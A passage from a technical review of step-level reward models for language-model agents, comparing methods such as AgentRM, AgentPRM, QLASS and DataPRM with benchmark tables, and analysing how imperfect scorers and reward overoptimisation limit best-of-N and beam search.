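The label depends on the agent as well as the step. A correct step gets a low label if the agent can't follow it up, and a wrong one gets a high label if the agent usually recovers. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) compares such labels with human annotations of mathematical reasoning and finds large deviations, regardless of the model's ability or the number of continuations. This is a serious problem for judging whether a step is correct, but much less so for planning, because a planner needs to estimate whether this particular agent is likely to finish from here. However, a scorer trained on one agent's continuations may give misleading scores to a planner that uses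 another agent.

### AgentRM: three ways to build the scorer

Xia and colleagues built three scorers from the same model, Llama 3 8B, and compared them with the same planner.

The first method learns values from tree search. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on expert trajectories for a quarter of their training instructions, then had it explore the rest in WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. For each instruction it explored, the agent ran 40 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search, adding up to five new actions per round and simulating each once. The scorer was trained to predict each state's average reward by minimising squared error.

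Using a tree reduces the number of attempts needed to label states, because each finished attempt contributes to the average of every state it passed through. Xia and colleagues discard states with fewer than three visits because averages from so few attempts are too noisy. The search visits promising states most often, so this filter probably removes more bad states than good ones.

The second scorer gets its step rewards indirectly. The agent makes 16 complete attempts per instruction, with no tree. Xia and colleagues then train a copy of the language model so that

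β log(π(trajectory) / π_ref(trajectory))

matches the attempt's final reward. Here π is the probability that the copy gives to the agent's actions, π_ref is the probability before training, and β is a constant. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product over its steps, so its logarithm is a sum, and each step's reward is its own term in that sum:

r(s, a) = β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

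Xia and colleagues set β to 0.05, so an action whose probability doubles gets a score of 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. The training data doesn't specify how to divide the final reward among the steps, so the model has to learn this from similar steps in other attempts.

The third scorer is a prompted judge with no training. It reads all five attempts together and returns the number of the best one. This avoids the tied scores that may have weakened the judge in ARMAP's comparison.

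The agent in the main test was Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning. The scorers had not been trained on six of the nine environments. Jericho consists of text adventure games, and PDDL consists of planning puzzles. ToolQuery contains questions about weather, films and academic papers, and ToolOperation contains tasks with to-do lists and spreadsheets. The scores measure partial progress out of 100, except in Maze, where they measure success. The last column shows results for a beam search that uses the tree-search scorer, keeps five partial trajectories and considers five actions for each.

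| Environment | Test tasks | Greedy | Tree values, best-of-5 | Implicit, best-of-5 | Judge, best-of-5 | Tree values, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 200 | 57.8 | 62.4 | 60.5 | 55.6 | 64.4 |
| ALFWorld | 134 | 51.1 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| ScienceWorld | 90 | 48.5 | 50.1 | 35.4 | 29.3 | 51.7 |
| BabyAI | 112 | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 71.2 |
| Jericho | 20 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 | 29.1 |
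| PDDL | 60 | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 | 41.4 |
| Maze | 25 | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| ToolQuery | 60 | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 | 79.3 |
| ToolOperation | 40 | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 | 40.6 |
| Overall | 741 | 52.7 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 52.1 | 63.3 |

Only the tree-search scorer clearly helped. The implicit scorer added 2 points overall, and the judge did slightly worse than a single greedy attempt. On ScienceWorld, choosing with the judge lowered the score by 19 points. Some of that loss may come from sampling, since five random attempts can each be worse than a greedy one, but Xia and colleagues don't report the average score of the sampled attempts.

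The tree-search scorer worked surprisingly well in new environments. Weighted by number of tasks, it beat greedy output by about 10 points on the six new environments and 8 on the three familiar ones. However, two thirds of the gain on new environments came from BabyAI, which has a lot in common with ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. On PDDL, best-of-5 did worse than one greedy attempt.

Xia and colleagues also measured how well the scorer ranks states, which ARMAP does not report. They took pairs of states with clearly different progress, measured by human-written subgoals for each task, and counted how often the scorer rated the state with more progress higher. The tree-search scorer was right for 94.7% of pairs in Maze and 77.0% in BabyAI, but only 57.9% in ToolOperation, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge was better on PDDL (70.7% against 65.4%) and ToolQuery (81.4% against 72.9%). These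 figures fit the planning results fairly well, as the scorer's largest gains were in Maze and BabyAI.

### Changing the agent, or hiding part of the record

All of the scorer's training states came from a Llama 3 8B agent, so Xia and colleagues tested it with five other agents. With Llama 3 70B, best-of-5 raised the overall score by 12.6 points, from 62.4 to 74.9. This gain was larger than the 8B agent's, and most of it came from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The smallest agent, with 1 billion parameters, gained 2.9 points. A scorer can therefore help an agent much stronger than the one that produced its data, so the data can come from a small agent, whose continuations take less compute to generate.

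Transfer also failed badly in one case. With Qwen2.5 14B as the agent, the ToolQuery score fell by 31.7 points, from 80.0 to 48.3, a drop hidden by a 7.2-point rise in the overall score. The fall is too large to be chance on 60 tasks. The same scorer had raised the ToolQuery score for Llama 3 70B, and had raised it by 12.8 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama agent. Xia and colleagues don't explain the drop. Either Qwen's sampled attempts were far worse than its greedy ones, or the scorer kept choosing bad attempts.

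Another experiment removed parts of the record that the scorer reads. The full record contains the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the environment's responses to all but the latest action. Removing either the reasoning or the responses alone lowered the overall score by less than half a point. Removing both lowered it from 61.5 to 58.3, so a scorer given only the actions retains nearly two thirds of the gain over greedy output.

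Xia and colleagues conclude that the scorer relies mainly on actions. This makes sense for WebShop, where the score did not change, because the actions include the search text and the options the agent selected. For example, an agent has to click on "20 watt" before it buys the 20-watt speakers. But the conclusion generalises poorly, since the Maze score fell from 80 to 44, below the greedy agent's 52, and the PDDL score fell from 33.3 to 25.4. In a maze, whether "move left" is a good action depends on where the walls are. A scorer that reads only actions may also learn what competent behaviour usually looks like without checking whether it worked.

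### AgentPRM: promise and progress

*AgentPRM*, by Xi and colleagues, adds a second training target. They argue that a scorer should learn the advantage, which they call "progress", as well as the action value, which they call "promise". Their example is a web agent that has to log in before it can post a comment. Going to the login page takes the agent away from its target page but is necessary.

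The example doesn't quite support the argument. An accurate Q already gives the login page a high value, because it accounts for what the agent does afterwards. Progress is more useful for reducing the harm from an inaccurate Q, and the loss function shows how it does this.

In an environment with predictable responses and no reward until the end, the value of a state equals the value of the action that led to it. The advantage is therefore the change in Q from one step to the next:

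A(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Let Mₜ be the scorer's prediction at step t and Qₜ its label. The loss for the step is

½(Mₜ − Qₜ)² + β[(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁)]²

Xi and colleagues set β to 1. Suppose two successive labels are 0.3 and 0.5. If the scorer predicts 0.4 and 0.6, both predictions are too high by 0.1, but the predicted change is right, so the second term is zero. If it predicts 0.4 and 0.4, the errors are the same size, but the predicted change is 0 instead of 0.2, so the second term is 0.04. The second term therefore penalizes errors that vary along an attempt more than errors that stay the same. This suits beam search, which compares several actions that continue from the same point, because an error shared by all of them doesn't affect their order.

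According to *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), earlier work on mathematics by Setlur and colleagues instead measured progress by adding the value under the current model to the advantage under a separate reference model. Adding the reference model's advantage can change which action ranks first at a given state, which the agent's own advantage can't do because it ranks actions exactly as Q does.

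### Labels without repeated continuations

Xi and colleagues also avoid returning to the middle of an attempt. The agent makes 16 complete attempts per instruction, and temporal-difference learning labels the earlier steps using the scorer's own predictions for later ones. Let δₜ = Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁ be the change in prediction at step t, with the true reward in place of the prediction at the last step. Without discounting, the label is

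Qₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The constant λ, here 0.95, makes later changes count for less. The WebShop attempts have at most 6 steps. In a 6-step attempt, the final reward has a weight of 77% (0.95⁵) in the first step's label, and the scorer's predictions along the way make up the other 23%. If the scorer predicts 0.4 throughout, the first step gets a label of 0.86 when the purchase is right and 0.09 when it is wrong. Each label is therefore close to the outcome of a single attempt, and the scorer averages over these outcomes as it fits many attempts that begin in similar ways.

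Continuing from every step 16 times used 1.9 times as many tokens as the method on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. The method also gave better results, reaching 76.0% success in the widest beam search on WebShop, compared with 70.5% for a scorer trained on continuations.

This comparison puts labels from continuations at a disadvantage. Xi and colleagues label a step 1 if any of its 16 continuations succeeds and 0 otherwise. A step with a 10% chance of success gets a label of 1 about 81% of the time, and a step with a 50% chance nearly always does, so the scorer can hardly learn the difference between them. Using the share of continuations that succeeded would have required no more continuations and might have closed the gap.

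### How much the step labels help beam search

Xi and colleagues compared AgentPRM with two simpler scorers. One is the whole-trajectory scorer whose results got worse as the beam widened. The other gives each step the attempt's final reward, so every step of a failed attempt gets a 0. These are success rates in percent on 100 WebShop instructions, where 8 × 8 means keeping eight partial trajectories and considering eight actions for each.

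| Agent and scorer | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B (greedy: 30.5) | | | |
| Whole trajectory | 19.5 | 18.5 | 8.0 |
| Final reward copied to steps | 30.0 | 50.0 | 57.5 |
| AgentPRM | 30.5 | 51.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B (greedy: 46.0) | | | |
| Whole trajectory | 51.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Final reward copied to steps | 50.5 | 59.0 | 54.5 |
| AgentPRM | 61.0 | 72.5 | 76.0 |

For the smaller agent, most of the improvement came from the simplest change, copying the final reward to each step. This adds no information about the attempt, but it raised success at the widest setting from 8.0% to 57.5%. The whole-trajectory scorer evidently failed because it had never learned from unfinished attempts, and fixing that required no continuations. AgentPRM added another 5 points, which could be chance with 100 instructions.

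The larger agent shows the opposite pattern. Copying the reward did no better than the whole-trajectory scorer, and only AgentPRM kept improving as the beam widened. It reached 76.0%, which is 30 points above the greedy agent and 19 above the whole-trajectory scorer, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. It is unclear why the two agents differ so much.

On BabyAI and TextCraft, the whole-trajectory scorer did not collapse in wide searches, but AgentPRM still had the best result in 17 of the 18 combinations of agent, environment and beam width. With the 3B agent and the widest beam, it reached 56.7% on TextCraft, compared with 44.3% for copied rewards. On BabyAI, the scores were much closer, at 89.8 and 89.1. Removing the progress term lowered results with both best-of-N and beam search, which suggests that the term adds a benefit beyond that of using labels that take less compute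 to produce.

### The best result or the average one

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, label an action with the best result found after it instead of the average:

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is any immediate reward, γ is a discount for delay, and the maximum is over the actions that the agent tried next. If three continuations score 0, 0 and 1, the label is 1 without discounting, whereas averaging would give 0.33. The average predicts what the agent will probably achieve. The maximum shows what it could achieve with good choices from then on, so it is the better guide if a planner will make those choices.

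Taking the maximum is also much safer here than in ARMAP's tree search, because Lin and colleagues take it over the environment's rewards instead of learned scores, so a 1 means that the agent did succeed. The label still tends to rise with the number of attempts, and their tree gives some actions more attempts than others. The tree branches only in the first three to five steps and stops expanding a branch that ends with no reward, so one unlucky attempt can leave a good action with a low label.

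At test time, the planner uses one-step lookahead, executing only the action with the highest predicted value at each step. The agent is Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on expert demonstrations. In this table, "perfect choice" means best-of-6 using the environment's true reward. The ScienceWorld and ALFWorld results are for unseen tasks.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned agent | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
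| Perfect choice among six attempts | 67.9 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
| QLASS | 70.3 | 66.4 | 82.8 |

A learned step score therefore beat perfect selection among finished attempts with the same search budget. This is possible because step scores change which actions the agent takes during an attempt, while best-of-N only selects from finished attempts. If the agent makes the same early mistake in all six attempts, even a perfect scorer can't correct it by choosing among them.

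But Lin and colleagues' best-of-N baseline looks suspiciously weak. Choosing perfectly among six attempts improved the ALFWorld score by only 2.2 points, whereas Xia and colleagues raised a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B agent's score from 71.6 to 94.8 using five attempts and a learned score. Lin and colleagues' six attempts were probably either very similar to one another or much worse than the greedy one. Their result shows that guiding an agent's steps can beat choosing among poor attempts, but not that it usually beats best-of-N.

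Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, describes a separate method also called AgentPRM. It returns to averaging rewards, but without a search tree. The agent makes 10,000 ordinary attempts at ALFWorld tasks, several per task, and the label for an action is the average reward of all the attempts that took it from the same state. Since a state is the entire history so far, few later states occur twice. The label for most late steps is therefore the outcome of one attempt, much like the copied rewards in Xi and colleagues' comparison.

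Choudhury argues that beam search is impractical when the environment's responses are unpredictable, because the planner can't list the states that might follow. The planner instead uses one-step lookahead with 16 candidate actions per turn. For the initial 3-billion-parameter agent, this raised success from 64.9% to 67.9%, a difference of about four tasks. After one round of reinforcement learning against the scorer, the agent reached 73.9% without lookahead and 84.3% with it. After three rounds, it reached 88.1% without lookahead and 91.0% with it.

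Choudhury also compared predicting a value for each action with learning which of two actions is better, and the results were about the same. In ARMAP, the pairwise objective did better in all 16 comparisons, but ARMAP could create a pair for every instruction. Choudhury needed two actions from the same state with clearly different values. Few states had such a pair, so the pairwise version had much less data.

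### Learning from demonstrations instead of rewards

A variant by Choudhury, InversePRM, does not use the programmed reward to train the scorer. It learns to distinguish an expert's steps from the agent's own. For each step, it computes

Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the current agent would take next. Training pushes this difference up for the expert's steps and down for the agent's. The difference is an estimate of the immediate reward, so the model learns values that would explain why the expert acts as it does.

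With 10,000 expert demonstrations, an agent trained against this scorer reached a success rate of 82.8% on ALFWorld after one round and 86.6% after two. Imitating the same demonstrations directly gave 63.4%, and the expert reached 91.0%.

This is closer to what ARMAP is for, but it shifts the human work to supplying an agent that is already good at the task. Choudhury's expert was a model trained with feedback from GPT-4o, which had access to hidden information about the environment. The labels also get worse as the agent improves, because training treats every step by the agent as a bad example, even those an expert would have taken.

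### Reading step scores from a trained agent

The implicit scorer in AgentRM compares the probabilities a language model assigns before and after training on rewards. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) uses the same kind of ratio to train agents. It fits a scorer to pairs of better and worse trajectories, then rewards each action according to how much more probable it is under the scorer than under the agent's previous version. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that the main attraction is that the agent never has to repeat part of an attempt to get a score for a single step.

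Oh and colleagues go further and train no scorer at all. Developers already train most agents by reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, called the reference. In theory, the best agent under such a penalty satisfies

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp(A*(s, a)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty and A* is the advantage, with the penalty counted as a cost. Taking logarithms gives

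A*(s, a) = β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

They call this the progress advantage. If the trained agent gives an action a probability of 0.30 and the reference gives it 0.10, the action scores β log 3, or 1.10β. An action whose probability fell from 0.10 to 0.05 scores −0.69β. Anyone who has both models can calculate these scores without new data.

Earlier work used the same ratio to estimate the reward itself. Oh and colleagues show that this interpretation fails when the environment's responses are unpredictable, because the reward then also depends on the values of the states before and after the response, which can't be determined from the ratio. Estimating the advantage from the ratio doesn't require those values.

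They tested the score with best-of-8 on four benchmarks, using two small open models from 2026 as agents. The benchmarks are WebShop; BFCL and AgentDojo, in which the agent uses software tools; and τ²-bench, in which it handles airline customers' requests. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Agent and choice | WebShop | τ²-bench airline | BFCL | AgentDojo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
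| Gemma 4 4B, greedy | 32.0 | 34.0 | 19.0 | 48.5 | 33.4 |
| Average of the eight attempts | 41.6 | 34.5 | 17.5 | 38.8 | 33.1 |
| Progress advantage | 45.0 | 48.0 | 19.0 | 43.3 | 38.8 |
| Perfect choice | 53.0 | 58.0 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, greedy | 21.0 | 60.0 | 42.5 | 94.8 | 54.6 |
| Average of the eight attempts | 26.4 | 64.8 | 38.5 | 89.0 | 54.7 |
| Progress advantage | 42.0 | 72.0 | 42.5 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
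| Perfect choice | 49.0 | 78.0 | 48.0 | 94.8 | 67.5 |

Oh and colleagues compared the progress advantage with random and perfect choice. It achieved 46% of the possible improvement over random choice for Gemma and 58% for Qwen. Three reward models trained for general conversations or reasoning problems did no better, or barely better, than random choice on average. Compared with one greedy attempt, however, the progress advantage gained nothing on BFCL and lost a few points on AgentDojo.

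Some of the gain may come from tuning. The theory gives a score for each token, which Oh and colleagues had to combine into a score for the attempt. They tried averages, minimums and maximums and report the best combination for each task, though they say that a single fixed combination still beats the other scorers.

How well the ratio works also depends on the reference model. Developers rarely publish the model from just before reinforcement learning, so Oh and colleagues used the earliest base model for many comparisons. To measure the effect of this substitution, they trained their own agent on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, then used the ratio to choose among 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. The ratio picked a successful attempt every time when the reference was the model from just before reinforcement learning, but beat random choice by only 4.1 points when the reference was the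 base model.

In FrozenLake, a game where the intended move happens only 80% of the time, even choosing by the true reference fell far short of perfect choice. This gap is probably inherent in the method, because an advantage measures how good a decision was when the agent made it and leaves out luck, while a planner choosing among finished attempts has to pick one that worked, even if it worked by luck.

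The method needs no reward during use, but its scores depend on the rewards the developer used in training. It also needs token probabilities from both models, which rules out most commercial agents. When the score comes from an agent's own training, it may miss the same things the agent misses. For example, an agent that never learned to check the wattage is unlikely to give a higher probability to the actions that check it.

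### Steps in data analysis

In data analysis, a step can look better or worse than it is. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, describe an agent that writes code to map deforestation risk near proposed roads. The code runs, and the agent reports that it has drawn a 5.5 km risk zone, but the zone isn't on the map. They call this a silent error. In another attempt, the agent guesses the name of a column in a data file and gets an error message, which helps it learn what the file contains. Existing step scorers accepted the step with the missing risk zone and penalised the wrong guess.

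Their scorer, DataPRM, gives a step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it contains a mistake that the agent can learn from and fix, and 0 if the attempt can't recover. The scorer can also run its own code and query other models about images and documents, so it isn't limited to what the agent opened.

The labels come from large language models rather than from continuations or a programmed reward. One model made a first pass over the steps, people checked the categories of error it had found, and a second model used these as examples to assign the final labels to more than 7,000 training examples. In 100 spot checks, the labels matched human judgement 86% of the time. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which has human labels for the steps of tool-using agents, finds that language models have a strong bias towards calling a step good.

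Another way to get step labels is to find where a failed attempt went wrong. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) does this to build test cases. In one version, an agent proposes a single action at one point in a known correct solution, and the action becomes a test case only if it differs in substance from the correct one. This isolates one mistake but can't show how mistakes build on each other. In the other version, the agent runs freely, a programmed check picks out the failures, and a language model identifies the faulty step. These failures are more realistic, but the labels again depend on a model's judgement.

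Qiu and colleagues tested DataPRM on DABStep, a set of data-analysis questions, with a 235-billion-parameter agent. They compared DataPRM with step scorers trained for mathematics and with a majority vote, which picks the most common answer without using a scorer.

| Method | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.66 | 37.11 | 38.00 |
| Agent scores its own attempts | 35.55 | 37.56 | 39.77 |
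| Mathematics scorer, 7B | 29.56 | 26.89 | 24.00 |
| Mathematics scorer, 72B | 30.22 | 31.33 | 29.11 |
| DataPRM, 4B | 37.11 | 39.77 | 40.89 |

DataPRM did best at every size, but at 16 attempts it was only 2.9 points better than the vote and 1.1 points better than the much larger agent scoring itself. On a second benchmark of 78 tasks, it solved 20 at best-of-16, and the vote solved 18. Checking by running code is also slow. It uses about 21,000 tokens per sample, three times as many as a 32-billion-parameter scorer that only reads.

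The mathematics scorers did worse than the vote at every size. With the 7-billion-parameter scorer, accuracy fell from 29.56% to 24.00% as the number of attempts rose from 4 to 16, even though the larger batches contained more correct answers.

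## Theory and simulation of search with an imperfect score

A larger batch of attempts contains more successes, but also more failures that a scorer can mistake for successes. This is how the mathematics scorers in Qiu and colleagues' comparison could make worse choices from 16 attempts than from 4. Whether extra attempts help depends on the kind of mistakes the scorer makes.

### How false positives cap best-of-N

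In the simplest case, the scorer either accepts or rejects each attempt. Let p be the share of attempts that succeed, t the share of successes that the scorer accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. The planner makes N independent attempts and picks one of the accepted ones at random. If the scorer rejects them all, the planner picks one of the N at random.

An attempt succeeds and passes the scorer with probability pt. It fails but still passes with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted attempts that are real successes is therefore

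pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

N does not appear in this formula. Extra attempts make it more likely that the scorer accepts one, but they don't make an accepted attempt more likely to be a success. The formula therefore gives a ceiling on the success rate of best-of-N.

Suppose that 20% of attempts succeed and that the scorer rejects 10% of successes and accepts 10% of failures. Then pt is 0.18 and (1 − p)f is 0.08, so the ceiling is 0.18/0.26, or 69.2%. The scorer accepts at least one of ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or 95.1%. Multiplying this by the ceiling gives 65.8%, and picking at random when the scorer accepts none adds another 0.1 percentage points.

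| Attempts | Success with this scorer (%) | Success with a perfect scorer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 42.3 | 48.8 |
| 5 | 54.5 | 67.2 |
| 10 | 66.0 | 89.3 |
| 20 | 69.1 | 98.8 |
| No limit | 69.2 | 100 |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a general version of this result. That version counts a batch with no accepted attempts as a failure, so it gives 18% for a single attempt, but the ceiling is the same.

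The ceiling is easier to work out in odds. The 20% agent starts with odds of success of 1 to 4, and the scorer multiplies them by t/f = 9, giving 9 to 4, or 69%. With the same scorer, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time can never pass 32%, while one that succeeds half the time can reach 90%. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on its first attempt therefore beats the 20% agent, however many attempts the 20% agent makes.

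False negatives do much less damage than false positives. A scorer that rejects half of all successes but never accepts a failure reaches 69% with 10 attempts and more than 99% with 50. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proves that false negatives alone slow the gain but don't cap it. When both kinds of error occur, false negatives also lower the ceiling, because it depends on the ratio t/f. In the example, halving the false positives raises the ceiling from 69% to 82%, while halving the false negatives raises it only to 70%.

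False negatives matter more when there are few attempts. Iyengar analysed a model that judges bug fixes from a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per bug, submitting only the fixes the judge rated above 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had no second attempt after a wrong rejection. With one attempt, the best policy was to ignore the judge. With two, it was to use a lenient threshold, and with four or more, a stricter one.

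These calculations assume that all tasks are equally hard. If the agent instead succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the others, it still averages 20%, but the ceiling falls from 69% to 43%. On the impossible tasks, more attempts can only produce more false positives. Real tasks often vary this much in difficulty. Llama 3 8B solves a set of 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

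### When a wrong answer has a cost

So far a false positive has counted the same as any other failure, but buying the wrong speakers is usually worse than buying nothing. In the 20% example, the scorer accepts 2.25 successes for every failure. If a wrong purchase costs more than 2.25 times what a right one earns, accepted attempts lose money on average, and it is best to make none.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies search with an imperfect score on programming problems. A language model keeps writing programs until one passes a benchmark's basic tests, and a much larger set of tests then shows whether that program is correct. The paper also gives a simple mathematical model. With the values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy and Llama solves them 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it solves them 13% of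 the time. The basic tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

On the first attempt, these values give 5.1 correct programs for every false positive. A rejection is evidence that the problem is hard, so the first one lowers the chance that it is easy from 58% to 17%. The ratio of correct programs to false positives then falls to 1.4 on the second attempt and 0.7 on the third. If a false positive does as much harm as a correct program does good, the model should stop after two attempts, even with unlimited compute.

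When the penalty for a false positive was ten times the reward for a success, the best number of attempts was zero for almost all the models considered. In experiments with actual programs, where the penalty was four times the reward, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. A planner can only take advantage of this if it is allowed to give up, and ARMAP's best-of-N always returns an attempt.

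A scorer's false-positive rate also depends on the agent. Iyengar found that the basic tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna 7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A false-positive rate measured on a weak agent's failures is therefore likely to be too low for a strong agent. This fits ARMAP's experiments, where several weak reward models helped Phi but harmed Llama 70B. Even so, Stroebl and colleagues found fewer wrong programs among the accepted ones from stronger models, because those models write fewer wrong programs.

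### What best-of-N selects from a continuous score

Most reward models give a continuous score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse best-of-N with such scores using ranks. An attempt's rank u is the share of the agent's attempts at the same instruction that would score lower, so it runs from 0 to 1. Let G(u) be the average true reward of attempts at rank u. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

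V(N) = ∫₀¹ G(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du

The formula holds because the planner chooses the highest-scoring attempt. That attempt's rank is below u only if all N attempts rank below u, which has probability uᴺ. The derivative, N uᴺ⁻¹, is the probability density of the chosen attempt's rank.

As N grows, the chosen attempt is more likely to come from the very top of the score distribution. The probability that it comes from the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 10% for N = 10, 47% for N = 64 and 63% for N = 100, the limit ARMAP used on Game of 24. A reward model's average accuracy is weak evidence of how well it performs on these attempts.

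Suppose that an attempt's chance of success equals its rank under the scorer, so that an attempt at rank 0.7 succeeds 70% of the time. The scorer then ranks a success above a failure in 83% of pairs, and best-of-64 succeeds 98% of the time. Now suppose that every attempt in the top 1% is a failure that the scorer ranks too high. Pairwise accuracy falls slightly, to 81%, but the success rate of best-of-64 falls to 51%. Best-of-10 still succeeds 81% of the time, so a test with ten attempts could easily miss the problem.

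V can fall only if G falls somewhere. An extra attempt changes the planner's choice only when it outranks the previous best, so its effect is G at the higher rank minus G at the lower one, which is never negative if G never falls. Gui and colleagues also prove that V has no more turning points than G. If the true reward rises with rank and then falls, V has at most one peak, and the planner can stop increasing N as soon as an extra attempt stops helping.

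### Why the largest errors matter most

Whether G falls at the top depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose successes have a true reward of 1 and failures 0, and the score is the true reward plus a random error. To score 5, a success needs an error of 4 and a failure needs an error of 5. A score of 5 is good evidence of success only if an error of 5 is much rarer than an error of 4.

Three common error distributions give different results. With Gaussian (bell-curve) errors, large errors become rare extremely quickly, so the evidence gets stronger as the score rises. With Laplace errors, each extra unit makes an error rarer by the same factor, so above a certain point a higher score adds no evidence. With heavy-tailed errors, such as Student's t, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so a very high score gives almost no information about the attempt.

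The table gives the chance that an attempt with a given score is a success, assuming 20% of all attempts succeed. Each distribution has a scale of 1, and Student's t has 3 degrees of freedom.

| Score | Gaussian errors (%) | Laplace errors (%) | Student's t errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 40 | 43 |
| 5 | 96 | 40 | 35 |
| 10 | >99.9 | 40 | 27 |
| 100 | >99.9 | 40 | 21 |

Best-of-N selects attempts with higher scores as N grows, so its success rate follows these columns from top to bottom. With Gaussian errors the success rate keeps improving, and with Laplace errors it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors it rises at first, then falls back towards the 20% success rate of a random attempt.

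The fall can start very late. Gui and colleagues simulated up to N = 512 attempts with Student's t errors. The curve turned down in every case with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, but it was still rising with 30, even though the theory implies it must eventually fall. A curve that rises throughout a test is therefore no evidence that it will keep rising at larger N.

Gaussian errors are safe only if they are equally large for good and bad attempts. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for successes and 2 for failures. An attempt that scores 4 is then a success only 4% of the time, compared with 20% for a random attempt. Errors could easily be unequal in this way for agents, because successful attempts at one instruction tend to be alike while failures can take almost any form. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, best-of-N got worse with more attempts even though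 the scorer's pairwise accuracy was 83%.

### How often real scores turn down

Gui and colleagues also ran tests on public collections of answers from real models. The collections contain 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models, on five benchmarks that cover mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. They tested 13 learned reward models on each benchmark, for 65 combinations of reward model and benchmark.

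In six combinations, all in programming, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than average. One reward model, Eurus 7B, did best with 2 attempts and lost 5.9 points by 32 attempts. Three others made results worse from the second attempt onwards and lost 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of these, Nemotron, has 340 billion parameters, so even a large reward model can make results worse.

The only other clear decline was in an artificial test on mathematics, where a reward model scored answers without seeing the questions. Accuracy peaked at 4 attempts and was 6.0 points lower at 256. It did not decline significantly when the question was masked but the prompt kept its normal format, so the unusual format may have caused the decline.

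These results are reassuring for chat reward models with up to 32 attempts, but they cover single answers, not agent trajectories. Counterexamples already exist for agents, including Qiu and colleagues' data-analysis agent and the AgentPRM comparison, where wider beams with a whole-trajectory scorer lowered success. A trajectory also contains more for a scorer to misjudge than a short answer. The rate of declines for trajectory reward models could be much higher than 4 in 65, but nobody has measured it in a comparable way.

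### The first measurements of overoptimisation

Researchers had often noticed that optimizing a learned score too hard makes results worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this carefully. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "true" reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers. They could then select answers by a small model's score and measure how the true reward changed.

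The true reward rose and then fell. They described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection or training has moved the outputs away from the original policy's. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The change in true reward was approximately

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α reflects the initial gain and β the harm from overoptimisation. Both depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

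For best-of-N, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. d grows very slowly, from 1.2 at 10 attempts to 1.9 at 100 and 2.4 at 1,000. If the peak were at 100 attempts, the true reward would return to its starting value at about 5 million. With reward models like these, ten attempts are unlikely to cause serious overoptimisation, but other reward models can fail much sooner, as the programming results show.

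Gao and colleagues point out that independent Gaussian errors would never have made the true reward fall, so their reward models must have made errors of another kind. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. ARMAP's training sets for WebShop and ALFWorld are close to that size. However, its pairs are probably much easier to tell apart than two ordinary chat answers, and some of its reward models helped weak agents after training on only 160 pairs.

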